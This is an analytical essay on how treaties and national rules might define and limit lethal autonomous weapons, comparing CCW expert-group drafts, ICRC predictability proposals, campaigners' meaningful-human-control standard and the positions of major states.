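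The expert group accepted part of this in 2018, when it agreed that purely technical characteristics may not be enough to describe LAWS because the technology changes quickly. It also agreed that a general threshold of autonomy could be difficult to set on technical criteria alone, because autonomy is a spectrum and one weapon can have different amounts of it in different functions. The group said self-learning and self-evolution needed further study.

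A second argument is that people can control the same hardware in one setting but not in another. The Pentagon, for example, classifies some homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew uses tactics that make the missile's sensor likely to find only the targets they selected. If the crew fired the same missile into an area where they had selected no targets, it would apparently count as autonomous. An inspector could not tell which category the missile belonged to by examining it in a warehouse.

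The legal tests also have the advantage of being familiar. Officers already have to decide whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and their lawyers have decades of practice in advising them. A commander who has never heard of online learning can still ask how often the weapon hits the wrong target and who will be nearby when it does. Legal tests also do not restrict a weapon merely for having autonomous features. The United States argued in 2024 that bans on such features could hold back precise weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians.

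These arguments are stronger against some technical features than others. A rule about neural networks might be out of date in five years, but a rule requiring a self-destruct timer or a means of deactivation probably would not be, because it states what the weapon must be able to do without specifying how. The sponsors of both papers recommend such devices as safeguards, so they seem to accept this. They object mainly to using technical features to decide which weapons are forbidden.

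Both groups also kept the questionable label "lethal". The seven European states applied it to the weapons, while the sponsors of the draft articles applied it to the force the weapons use. Article 36 (2023) objected to the word in the draft articles because death is a possible outcome of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon.

By December 2025 the expert group had provisionally settled on describing lethal autonomous weapon systems by their function. Its *Rolling text* (2025) characterises such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. It does not mention learning or any particular kind of software.

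### The charge of circularity

The complaint that China's ban duplicates existing law applies even more directly to a definition based on legality. A rule against unlawful weapons also will not help a government that is unsure whether the law forbids a weapon. Anand and Puscas found agreement across all the 2022 proposals that states must not develop weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but governments disagreed over whether this needed a new law.

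The complaint that such a commitment only restates existing law is strongest against the draft articles, because their sponsors practically concede it. Article 7 provides that the articles clarify existing requirements but do not create any legal obligation. The complaint applies somewhat less to the seven European states. They say the weapons they would outlaw are already unlawful, but their commitment also covers development, production and acquisition.

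Defenders of both texts can reply that making a general rule more specific is useful even when it forbids nothing new. Driving at ninety through a village was illegal as dangerous driving before there were speed limits, but a posted limit lets the driver and the police tell that it breaks the law without arguing about what "dangerous" means.

There is evidence that governments need this kind of help. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), published by Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, treats the dispute over whether existing law is adequate as a sign of dangerous confusion about how it applies. It quotes an ICRC warning that some states may develop and use autonomous weapons that others consider unlawful. The ICRC (2026) has since argued that armies are loosening their limits on where and against what they use such weapons. It adds that this trend, along with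 swarms and AI in targeting, risks eroding existing legal limits. However, both organisations want binding rules, which the draft articles would not provide.

Another reply is that the new texts apply to weapon designers. The rules on attacks are addressed to the people who plan and carry them out, and an engineer writing recognition software is not usually one of them. But an engineer's choices help determine what an autonomous weapon will attack years later. The United States has itself observed that these weapons seem unique in how far they allow people to consider targeting issues during development. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons, but it does not specify what to test or what result is good enough.

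The circularity charge therefore fails if designers or commanders can learn something from a text that they could not easily have worked out from the general law. The draft articles add less of this than their length suggests. Their firmest provisions, such as the ban on designing weapons to target civilians, largely repeat rules that every army already accepts. The specific measures, such as testing and limits on duration, are mostly things that states "should" do or "may" consider, and the articles give no figures for the limits.

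The conditions in the European paper are more demanding, because governments would have to meet them before developing or using a weapon. But "appropriate" control and "sufficient" understanding have no numerical thresholds either, so each government would decide for itself what they mean, at least until states agreed on more precise definitions.

### Whether a commander in name is enough

Suppose a general signs an order releasing a hundred armed drones over a border region. He cannot recall the drones, does not know how they choose their targets and has not seen any test results. His superiors know that he gave the order.

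The European ban would probably not cover these drones. Deploying a weapon is an act of command, so whenever an army deliberately deploys one, at least one officer has taken responsibility for it. If that officer's signature is enough to create a responsible chain of command, a government could hardly violate the ban on purpose. The ban would then apply only to machines that activate themselves or have escaped from their users.

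The seven states expect more than a signature, but they put this requirement in the conditions for weapons outside the outright ban. Under these conditions, a responsible chain of command includes human responsibility for the decision to deploy and for defining and validating the rules under which the weapon operates. Commanders and operators must understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. The general fails that condition, so his drones are forbidden even though the outright ban does not cover them. If negotiators kept the ban and dropped the conditions, which would be the easier compromise, the text would no longer prohibit his drones.

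Some governments have proposed a standard that would exclude commanders like the general. The United Nations reported in 2024 that several states consider human input insufficient if it does not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages its targets. The general ordered the attack, but his order had little effect on which vehicles or people the drones selected. Adding that standard to the European ban would widen it considerably.

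Under the draft articles, the general is responsible even if he understands nothing about the drones. The United States explains that armies carry out their legal duties through commands and that no single person has to perform every duty. One officer may test the weapon, another set its boundaries and a third launch it. This account is realistic and allows for control exercised long before launch, but it also makes it easy for each officer to assume that somebody else has checked.

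The United States makes a better argument against nominal command by distinguishing judgment from control. It told the Secretary-General that an operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgment if he is "reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. The same is true of a general who signs everything he is given. A machine can also take control in a way that serves people's intentions, as when an American fighter's computer takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground and then returns the aircraft to him.

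Some sponsors of the draft articles do not share the American objection to the word "control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 Britain and Australia supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

A state can accept blame for a drone strike, pay the victims' families and discipline the general, even if nobody could have foreseen or prevented what the drones did. Responsible command therefore cannot by itself distinguish controllable weapons from uncontrollable ones, so both texts also need a requirement about what people can know beforehand. The European text requires weapons to act in a "foreseeable manner", and the draft articles require effects that people can anticipate and control. These requirements could exclude far more weapons than the clauses about command, depending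 on how much foresight governments demand.

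## Definitions by predictability and by meaningful human control

Predictability is one condition among several in the European paper and the draft articles. The ICRC makes it the main test and would ban any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot adequately predict. Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and many governments prefer a broader standard, meaningful human control, which also requires that people have the time, information and means to intervene. The ICRC and the campaigners would separately ban autonomous weapons that target people.

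### Why the Red Cross objects to unpredictability

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to limit autonomous weapons but left open whether the limits should be legally binding. In May 2021 it recommended a treaty. The ICRC (2021) proposed to ban autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and to ban those that apply force against people. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets and on how long, how widely and how often they attack. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

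This scheme does not fault weapons for autonomy alone. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons is broad enough to include some that armies have used for years, such as the systems that some tanks use to shoot down incoming rockets. Most autonomous weapons run on their own only for short periods, in places without civilians, and nearly all have an operator watching. The ICRC bases its proposed limits largely on this practice, though it doesn't think the practice answers every concern.

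The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026; version dated December 2025) sets out the legal argument for requiring predictability. Humanitarian law requires people, not machines, to judge whether an attack is lawful. Nobody judges the individual strikes once the weapon is active, so the person who activates it must judge beforehand whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the area where it operates and at any time while it is active. The user can do this only if they know what could trigger the weapon and have kept the number of possible outcomes small. Otherwise, the ICRC argues, using it is "tantamount to blind firing".

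This argument relies partly on the ICRC's view that each attack begins at activation, and the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

Understanding, predicting and explaining are different abilities. To understand a weapon, its users must know what its sensors measure, what profile it compares those measurements with, and how it reacts if an enemy tries to deceive it. Predicting means knowing what the weapon will hit in the place where they intend to use it. Explaining means accounting afterwards for why it struck a particular person or object. Without an explanation, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful strike.

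A weapon that fails on any one of these would seem to fall under the ban, because its users could not understand, predict *and* explain it. But in the summary of its December 2025 paper, the ICRC describes the banned weapons as ones that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict *or* explain. Read strictly, that covers only weapons that fail on all three, as under China's test, so a weapon that people could predict but not explain would be exempt. The ICRC's reasons support the wider reading, so this is probably loose drafting, but negotiators would have to settle which reading applies.

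The ban covers both the design of a weapon and its use. No army may have a weapon whose software is so opaque that neither the lawyers reviewing it nor the soldiers using it can tell what it will attack. The ban also forbids using a weapon in a setting where it is unpredictable, even if it is predictable elsewhere. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack a certain type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it.

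This goes further than the draft articles, whose outright ban would not cover even an erratic drone if a commander could lawfully release it in mid-ocean. The ICRC reads the existing rule on indiscriminate weapons more strictly. In its view, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in "all of the normal or expected circumstances", so a drone built for land warfare would not be lawful just because it could be used lawfully in a hypothetical naval battle.

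Of the four senses of "uncontrollable", the ICRC bases its ban on unpredictability, which usually also means that users cannot limit the weapon's effects. It does not ban a weapon merely because nobody can watch or stop it. For permitted weapons, users must provide supervision and a means of deactivation "to the maximum extent feasible". If they cannot, the weapon needs an effective means of destroying or neutralising itself. The radar-hunting drone that keeps radio silence could therefore be lawful, even though nobody can supervise it.

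### How much prediction is enough

The ICRC accepts that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, since their users never know the exact target, time and place of a strike. Its proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons therefore needs a threshold. In 2021 the ICRC expressed that threshold with the word "sufficiently", and it now writes that users must be able to predict effects with a "reasonable degree of certainty". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the proposals, the debate would turn to what counts as an unpredictable weapon. The ICRC said it wanted to work out with states exactly what the bans would cover.

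A manufacturer's accuracy figure is not enough to predict what a weapon will attack, because that also depends on what is in the area where it is used. Suppose that a drone's software recognises 95 out of every 100 tanks and mistakes one tractor in every 100 for a tank. In a desert with 20 tanks and no tractors, it will attack about 19 tanks and nothing else. In a farming region with 20 tanks and 2,000 tractors, it will attack about 19 tanks and 20 tractors, so more than half of its strikes will hit tractors even though its error rates are the same.

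The drone is statistically predictable in both places, because its commander can work out the proportion of wrong strikes in advance. That kind of predictability cannot be enough. The ICRC instead requires a user to know enough to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. In the farming region the commander knows it will be, so he must not launch. This legal threshold is as vague as the law it relies on, and the ICRC proposes no maximum error rate.

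The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of strikes. If each strike has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong object, a swarm that carries out fifty independent strikes has about a 64 per cent chance of making at least one such error. If the drones share a flaw, their errors will not be independent, and many may make the same mistake at once. This is a reason to limit the scale of an attack as well as its area, as the ICRC proposes.

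The ICRC is especially doubtful about swarms, whose members can interact in ways that nobody programmed. It argues that people can describe such behaviour only as a probability distribution, and it finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. One possible objection is that artillery also relies on probabilities. Firing tables give the spread of shells around an aim point, and that spread does not lead lawyers to consider howitzers indiscriminate.

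Artillery is more predictable than recognition software in two ways, although the ICRC does not put it in these terms. Shells scatter around a place that somebody chose, so most of the errors land nearby, while recognition software makes errors wherever something resembles the target, which may be anywhere in the area. Firing tables also stay roughly valid from one battlefield to the next. The software's error rate, measured in trials, holds only if the battlefield resembles the trials, and enemies will try to make it different. The ICRC notes that hacking, decoys and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than machines are in peacetime.

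Machine learning raises the largest question about the ban's scope. The ICRC gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as an example of weapons likely to have unpredictable effects. Many new drones recognise targets with software trained on images, so on a broad reading the ban could cover much of what armies are now developing. The ICRC's argument is strongest for a rarer kind of weapon, one whose functioning changes after an attack has begun, because states must review a weapon again whenever a modification alters its function or effects, and they cannot do so during an attack.

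If the ban covers only weapons that keep learning after launch, it is easy to apply and armies would give up little at present. If it covers trained software in general, it would matter a great deal, but the major military powers would probably reject it. The ICRC's word "likely" leaves room to permit a particular weapon if its users can show that they know what it will do. That seems right in principle, because trained software that no longer changes and has passed thousands of varied trials may be more predictable than a simple heat sensor that fires at any engine.

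Users must also understand the weapon, because understanding lets them predict its behavior in conditions that nobody has tested. Doctors could predict aspirin's effects well enough for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they had learned from millions of patients much like the next one. A weapon may be used in conditions unlike its tests, and a commander who does not know what its recognition software responds to cannot tell which change of season, camouflage or terrain will make the test results worthless.

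Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that machines will comply with the law better than frightened or exhausted soldiers. The ICRC replies that people bear the legal duties whichever weapon they use, so the right comparison is between a person attacking a target they chose and a person releasing a weapon at targets they did not choose. In the ICRC's view, the second person always knows less about the consequences. The point about knowledge is convincing, but it does not settle which method kills fewer civilians. A person who chooses every target may still choose badly, so answering that question requires evidence about particular weapons.

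By August 2026 the expert group's draft contained a narrower version of the ban, which prohibited using lethal autonomous weapon systems if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged governments, who were still negotiating the wording, to keep both this provision and a separate requirement that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but asked for additions so that the text "does not merely restate the provisions of IHL". It therefore seems to agree that a ban on unpredictable weapons mostly makes existing law more specific.

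### The campaigners' treaty

The organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In 2019, the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School built a draft treaty outline around it. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adopted the outline and issued it as *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

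The campaign summarised the outline's three elements in its *FAQ Treaty Elements* (2020). States would accept a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban particular kinds of weapon that find and attack targets on their own and are "by their nature" morally or legally objectionable. For all other systems, they would accept specific duties to ensure that people keep control in practice.

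In *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policymakers, the campaign described the prohibitions more simply, asking governments to prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems designed to target humans. That year, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch kept the words "by their nature" in their version of the ban.

The treaty would apply to many more weapons than it banned. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024), the campaign includes any system that detects a target with sensors and can apply force to it for a time without direct human approval, which covers the naval guns. In September 2025 the campaign also urged the expert group to keep its description of the weapons broad, because states can work out prohibitions and duties only for systems that the text covers (Stop Killer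 Robots' *Box I* (2025)).

The International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) found that states, like the campaigners, often recommended prohibiting weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control. The states also named many of the same components of that control, including explainability, predictability, reliability and limits on time and place. The campaigners treat predictability as one part of their standard, whereas the ICRC would ban weapons for being unpredictable.

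The words "by their nature" limit the campaigners' ban much as "under any circumstances" limits the draft articles. A drone that hunts lorries is not uncontrollable by nature, even if an army could misuse it in a town, because it could be under meaningful control for twenty minutes on an empty military road. The ban would probably cover weapons that no user can understand, that rewrite their own targeting rules after launch, or that nobody can confine to an area or a period. The campaigners respond that their treaty does not depend on the ban alone, because an army that sent the drone into a town without adequate control would still breach the general obligation.

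### The parts of meaningful human control

In June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC brought experts together in Stockholm to work out what human control would require in practice. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They started from human control partly because it does not depend on any particular technology and so would remain useful as machines change.

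"Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems", a 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC, identifies three kinds of measure for keeping human control over a weapon. An army can restrict the weapon itself, for instance by allowing it only certain targets or fitting a fail-safe. It can control the surroundings, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out. It can also have a person supervise the weapon and intervene. These measures are meant to give the user "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in an attack and the ability to limit them.

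These measures give users what they need for control, and the most basic need is information. Before the attack, the user has to know how the weapon behaves and who is likely to be in the area. During the attack, the user needs to know whether anything has changed, because a decision that was sound an hour earlier may not be sound if a bus full of evacuees has since turned on to the road.

Information is of little use to an operator who has no time to think about it. The ICRC warned in 2021 that greater speed, scale and reliance on machine learning would reduce operators' ability to understand what they see, deliberate and act. An operator who sees a bus two seconds before impact has almost no time to consider what to do. There is also evidence that people often trust machines too readily even when they have more time.

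Intervention requires a working link to the weapon and a command that takes effect before the strike. According to the ICRC, the existing duty to take precautions may require a commander to forgo an autonomous weapon that acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and to use another feasible weapon that would let a person stop the strike and spare civilians. The ICRC also holds that a self-deactivation device does not by itself satisfy that duty.

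Limits on place and duration, by contrast, do not depend on anyone watching. If a weapon can operate only within two square kilometres of open sea and switches itself off after fifteen minutes, little can go wrong that the user did not foresee. The longer it runs and the further it travels, the more likely it is that conditions have changed since launch. The campaign Stop Killer Robots claimed in *Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems* that states broadly agree that control requires limits on time, space and target profiles.

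Limits on the type of target have the same effect. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A warship remains a military target throughout an attack. A civilian lorry is one while it carries troops and stops being one when they get out, but it looks the same to a sensor either way. An autonomous weapon that matches the sound and shape of an enemy submarine is therefore much less likely to strike something protected than one that looks for utility trucks.

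One element of human control can partly make up for another. The crew of a naval gun has only seconds to react, but the gun fires at missiles over the sea, so there are few mistakes for the crew to catch. An armed drone over a city needs much closer supervision because many more mistakes are possible. A standard that required five minutes of human deliberation before every strike would prohibit the gun, with no obvious benefit to civilians, but might permit the drone.

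### Responding to reasons

Lists of measures do not explain what makes control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the theory they thought policymakers and designers lacked. They started from "guidance control", an idea that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain when people are responsible for their actions. Roughly, a person guides an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding would respond to a good reason to act otherwise. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road is guiding the car even when no child appears.

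Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two requirements for machines. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

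Suppose a commander sends drones against a column of tanks to stop it from reaching a bridge. The column halts halfway there, and the crews climb out with their hands up. The commander's reason for attacking is gone, and there is now a strong moral reason not to. If the drones attack anyway, they are not tracking the reasons that mattered, even though they hit exactly the vehicles he assigned.

Control in this sense is less demanding than "a human in the loop" in some cases and more demanding in others. It does not require a person to approve each strike, so a system that runs unattended could in principle satisfy both conditions if its designers and users had prepared it well enough. But the presence of an operator is not sufficient, because an operator who confirms every alert without thinking adds nothing to the machine's response to reasons.

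If the tracking condition requires the weapon itself to recognise every morally important fact, no existing autonomous weapon meets it. This conclusion can be avoided by applying the condition to the weapon and its setting together. A gun that cannot recognise civilians does not need to if its crew has made sure that none can enter its field of fire. Limits on where a weapon is used and what it may target can therefore make up for some of what it cannot recognise.

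The tracing condition has a different weakness, because the necessary knowledge may be spread among several people. For example, an engineer may understand the drones' recognition software but know nothing about the border region where the army sends them, while the general who sends them knows the region but not the software. If either of them counts as the person who understands the system, the condition is nearly as easy to meet as a requirement that a commander be responsible in name only. The condition is effective only if at least one person understands both the machine and its use well enough to foresee what might happen.

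Philosophers have also disputed what it means for a weapon to respond to people's reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found an ambiguity in the theory and tried to resolve it. One question is what the weapon should do when the people behind it have conflicting reasons. Its designer may have built it to hold fire in doubtful cases, while the commander wants it to attack. A treaty could give priority to the law, but then much of the definition's content would again come from humanitarian law.

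### Whether anyone can measure it

Critics of the term "meaningful" complain that a soldier cannot tell whether a given amount of control is enough. Several components of control are easy to measure. An inspector can record how many seconds an operator has to decide, how many alerts arrive in an hour and how often the operator rejects one, as well as the weapon's area and duration of operation and its error rate in trials. But there is no agreed formula for combining these measurements, for example to decide how much larger the area can be if the operator has a better video link.

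The campaign replied in its 2020 FAQ that states can decide during treaty negotiations what counts as meaningful and how existing weapons fit the standard. An assessment of weapons already in service might help them. Many treaties get their definitions this way. But governments would have to accept a principle before knowing which of their own weapons it forbids. Those that suspect it would forbid weapons they want to keep have good reason to refuse, or to accept the principle and later argue for a very weak version of it.

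Boulanin and colleagues counted "appropriate levels of human judgement" and "sufficient level of human involvement" among the rival phrases. They thought that all of them recognised a need for some human control, and found that the disagreement was about how and when people should exercise it. Replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate" would therefore not make the standard any easier to apply, because those details would still be missing.

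Other parts of humanitarian law use similarly imprecise terms. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths make an attack "excessive", yet officers have to apply the rule and courts can judge clear breaches. Civilian industry standards are more specific. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that standards for aircraft autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for supervision, deactivation or fail-safes, predictability and operating limits. So it is possible to write measurable rules about control for one kind of machine at a time.

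The comparison with aircraft is limited because aviation engineers can test an autopilot for thousands of hours in the conditions it will meet, and nobody is trying to deceive it. A weapons standard would have to rely more on restricting the conditions of use and less on past performance. It would also have to differ for a naval gun and a small drone. Negotiators could reasonably put the general principle in the treaty and specific figures in annexes, which are easier to revise. Without such figures, the requirement for "meaningful" control would be clear only in extreme cases, and each government would interpret it for itself in the others.

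### The ban on targeting people

A weapon can target people and still be under control in all four senses. For example, a machine gun behind a fence at a military base could be set to fire at anyone who enters a marked strip of land. Its operators would know exactly what triggers it, and they could watch the strip on camera and switch the gun off. The ICRC and the campaigners would still forbid it because it targets people.

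In 2021 the ICRC reported that remote-controlled sentry guns at certain borders and military bases could already select human targets by themselves. As far as it knew, a person still had to authorise each use of force, but manufacturers had offered versions that needed no authorisation. Apart from anti-personnel mines, the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons then in use against people.

The ICRC replies on legal grounds that the gun is less predictable than it looks. Its operators can predict that it will fire at a human shape, but not whether the law will protect that person when it fires. Soldiers are lawful targets until they surrender or wounds leave them defenceless, which can happen within seconds. No single gesture reliably signals surrender. For example, Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.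 A soldier laying down a rifle may also produce much the same sensor readings as one preparing to raise it.

Civilians are also difficult to classify, because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but is a lawful target while he steals them to help the enemy, and the two thefts can look identical. Using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise people who are wounded or surrendering might also break the ancient rule against denying quarter, which means refusing to leave survivors.

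These arguments are strong for towns and open battle but weaker for the fenced strip, where the operators can be fairly sure that no civilian will wander in, although a soldier might still try to surrender. In such cases, a total ban goes further than the legal argument requires. The ICRC writes that it finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, but it does not say that every use would be illegal.

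The campaigners and the ICRC also make a moral case that does not depend on error rates. The ICRC warns of "death by algorithm", in which a machine process determines who dies. Unlike a person, a machine cannot choose to show mercy when killing would be lawful. The International Human Rights Clinic quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that respect for human dignity requires whoever kills to recognise the victim as human, understand what the loss of a life means and conclude rationally that the killing is justified, none of which a machine can do.

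An artillery shell can't either, and gunners regularly kill soldiers they have never seen. Defenders of the moral argument therefore have to show that selecting people by profile is worse than shelling a place where people are. They can answer that a gunner decides to use force against a particular place at a particular moment, and that the gunner can ask whether the resulting deaths are justified. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that decision about the strike that kills. The difference is real, but some people will find it decisive while others will care mainly about how many die, and evidence is unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

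The distinction between people and objects is also less clear than it sounds, because a drone that attacks a tank will usually kill the crew, who may have been about to surrender. The ICRC acknowledges that its ethical concerns extend to all autonomous weapons that endanger people, but considers them most acute when a weapon targets a person directly. It also concedes that people who share these concerns do not always make clear whether the concerns should rule out all autonomous weapons or only some. The ICRC draws the line at direct targeting, which leaves armies free to attack military vehicles with autonomous weapons and lets engineers apply the rule by checking whether a target profile represents a person.

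In August 2026 the ICRC proposed treaty language to that effect. It would prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The last part would plausibly cover a drone that homes in on a particular person's phone. In support of the ban, the ICRC also argued that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It added that armed groups and criminals might acquire the weapons too.

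None of this makes the fenced gun uncontrollable in the ordinary sense, but the proposal does contain a strict rule about control. Autonomous weapons select their own targets, so a ban on using them against people means that a person must choose every human target. A supervisor with an off-switch is not enough. A government could promise to give up uncontrollable weapons without accepting this rule, and the ICRC's separation of its two bans makes that easy. The promise would then not cover the weapons the campaigners object to most strongly.

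## The case that existing law is enough

Russia and Israel argue that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The United States, Turkey and India also resist a new treaty, but they give different reasons and would accept different alternatives.

The case that existing law is enough is strongest when it starts from humanitarian law. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh civilian harm and take precautions apply to an autonomous weapon as they do to a bomber, so an army that fires a weapon too erratic to aim is already breaking them. These duties bind armies today, whereas a new treaty would take years to negotiate and would bind only the governments that joined it. A new promise would either repeat the law and add nothing, or go further and forbid weapons that armies could use lawfully.

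### What each government objects to

Russia told the other CCW parties in September 2026 that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide on its "forms and methods", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). In a 2024 submission, which the United Nations published alongside those of other governments, Russia had called even "rules of conduct" premature and dismissed "meaningful human control" as a phrase with no legal bearing. But it also wrote that "a human operator or an upper-level control system" should be able to deactivate the weapon. The upper-level system could be another computer, so this wording would not necessarily require that a human be able to switch the weapon off.

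Russia would also leave "ammunition" out of the definition of LAWS, but it does not specify whether drones that destroy themselves by hitting their targets count as ammunition. If they do, Russia's definition would exclude many of the drones that its forces fly in Ukraine.

Israel separates the rules of humanitarian law, such as the ban on attacking civilians, from practical matters that help soldiers follow those rules, such as control, predictability and reliability. It wrote in 2024 that no rule of international law requires human control over weapons and that such control is "not an end in and of itself". This argument has some merit, because control is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lawful attack. A gunner has no control over a shell after firing it but may still be acting lawfully, and a pilot with perfect control of an aircraft can unlawfully bomb a market.

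But governments often regulate a practical matter because they cannot judge the result in time. For example, airlines must limit pilots' working hours, although fatigue alone does not determine whether a flight lands safely. The ICRC would also dispute Israel's premise, because it argues that a commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot make the judgments the law already requires.

The United States shares Israel's view that the law is adequate, but it puts more weight on what machines do well. In 2024, under the previous administration, it told the Secretary-General that armies have for decades used weapons that select and engage targets "without legal controversy". Its examples were the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. It judges such weapons by whether they do what the commander intended. It rejects any fixed level of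 human judgment because computers perform some tasks better than people, and it expects them to take over more tasks as engineers improve them. On this argument, the drawbacks of a treaty that fixed a minimum of human control would grow every year.

The United States has preferred guidance, such as the draft articles and the Political Declaration it launched in 2023, over a treaty. In its September 2026 statement, it asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, smaller groups on legal and technical problems, and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. The statement did not reject a treaty. In November, however, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States, Russia and Israel had considered the demands for a new protocol premature and excessive, and that the parties had put the question off until 2028.

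Turkey is more worried about what other governments might later claim it has accepted. Before the expert group adopted its report on 4 September, the Turkish delegate stated a long list of reservations, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey regards the characterisation of LAWS as descriptive. It reads "must" in the agreed elements as referring only to duties that each state already has, and it does not accept that "control and human judgment" is a new legal standard or requires constant direct control. It does not want the group's work ever to become the basis for a binding treaty. It also insisted that nothing in the report obliges a state to share source code or training data, which is an understandable concern for a country that exports armed drones.

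India comes closest to accepting new rules. It called the 2026 elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wants the expert group to keep meeting, partly so that states can compare how they apply the elements at home. It does not claim that existing law settles everything. In 2024 it acknowledged that autonomous weapons raise legitimate legal and ethical questions, and it supported measures to reduce their risks. But it objects to "stigmatisation", fearing that a treaty would discredit technologies that developing countries need for civilian purposes. It also stresses that states live in "differing security realities". Unlike most supporters of a ban, India has two nuclear-armed neighbours.

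### The Pentagon's own rule

The United States has a written rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, more specifically, that a weapon complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing.

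That requirement would work as a definition of one kind of uncontrollable weapon, one that keeps operating after it has gone beyond the limits people set for it. The United States could accept the same wording in a treaty without giving up any weapon that complies with its own directive.

A treaty would, however, take away the freedom to change the rule. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon if the military need is urgent, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking another government. President Trump ordered it to do so in a June 2026 memo. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memo requires the update to account for the rapid progress of AI, but also acknowledges the need for oversight of autonomous weapons. A Bloomberg story, which appeared in Spanish in Formosa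 Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, gave the deadline as 90 days, which would have fallen in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic shows what relying on existing law alone means in practice. According to AP, Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Both sides could have agreed that the military should obey the law, but they disagreed about whether anything else should limit it and who decides what is lawful.

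### Whose reading of the law

The five governments are not all bound by the same law. Only Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I. The other four have to follow its rules only where those rules are also customary law, and Turkey expressly declined to accept that the "must" paragraphs in the expert group's report reflect settled customary law.

They also disagree about what the law requires. Russia calls human control an important limitation, Israel denies that any rule demands it, and the United States thinks the word "control" obscures the real issue. Brazil, which wants a treaty, told the September meeting that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If so, a ban on unpredictable weapons would add no burden, and the governments that call existing law sufficient would have little reason to oppose it.

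Austria warned at the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". This is the best reply to Russia's proposal that each state choose its own forms of control. Under that proposal, two armies could both claim to keep their weapons under human control, one because an operator watches every strike and the other because an officer approved the software a year earlier. Governments would also disagree about what a treaty means, but they would be interpreting the same text.

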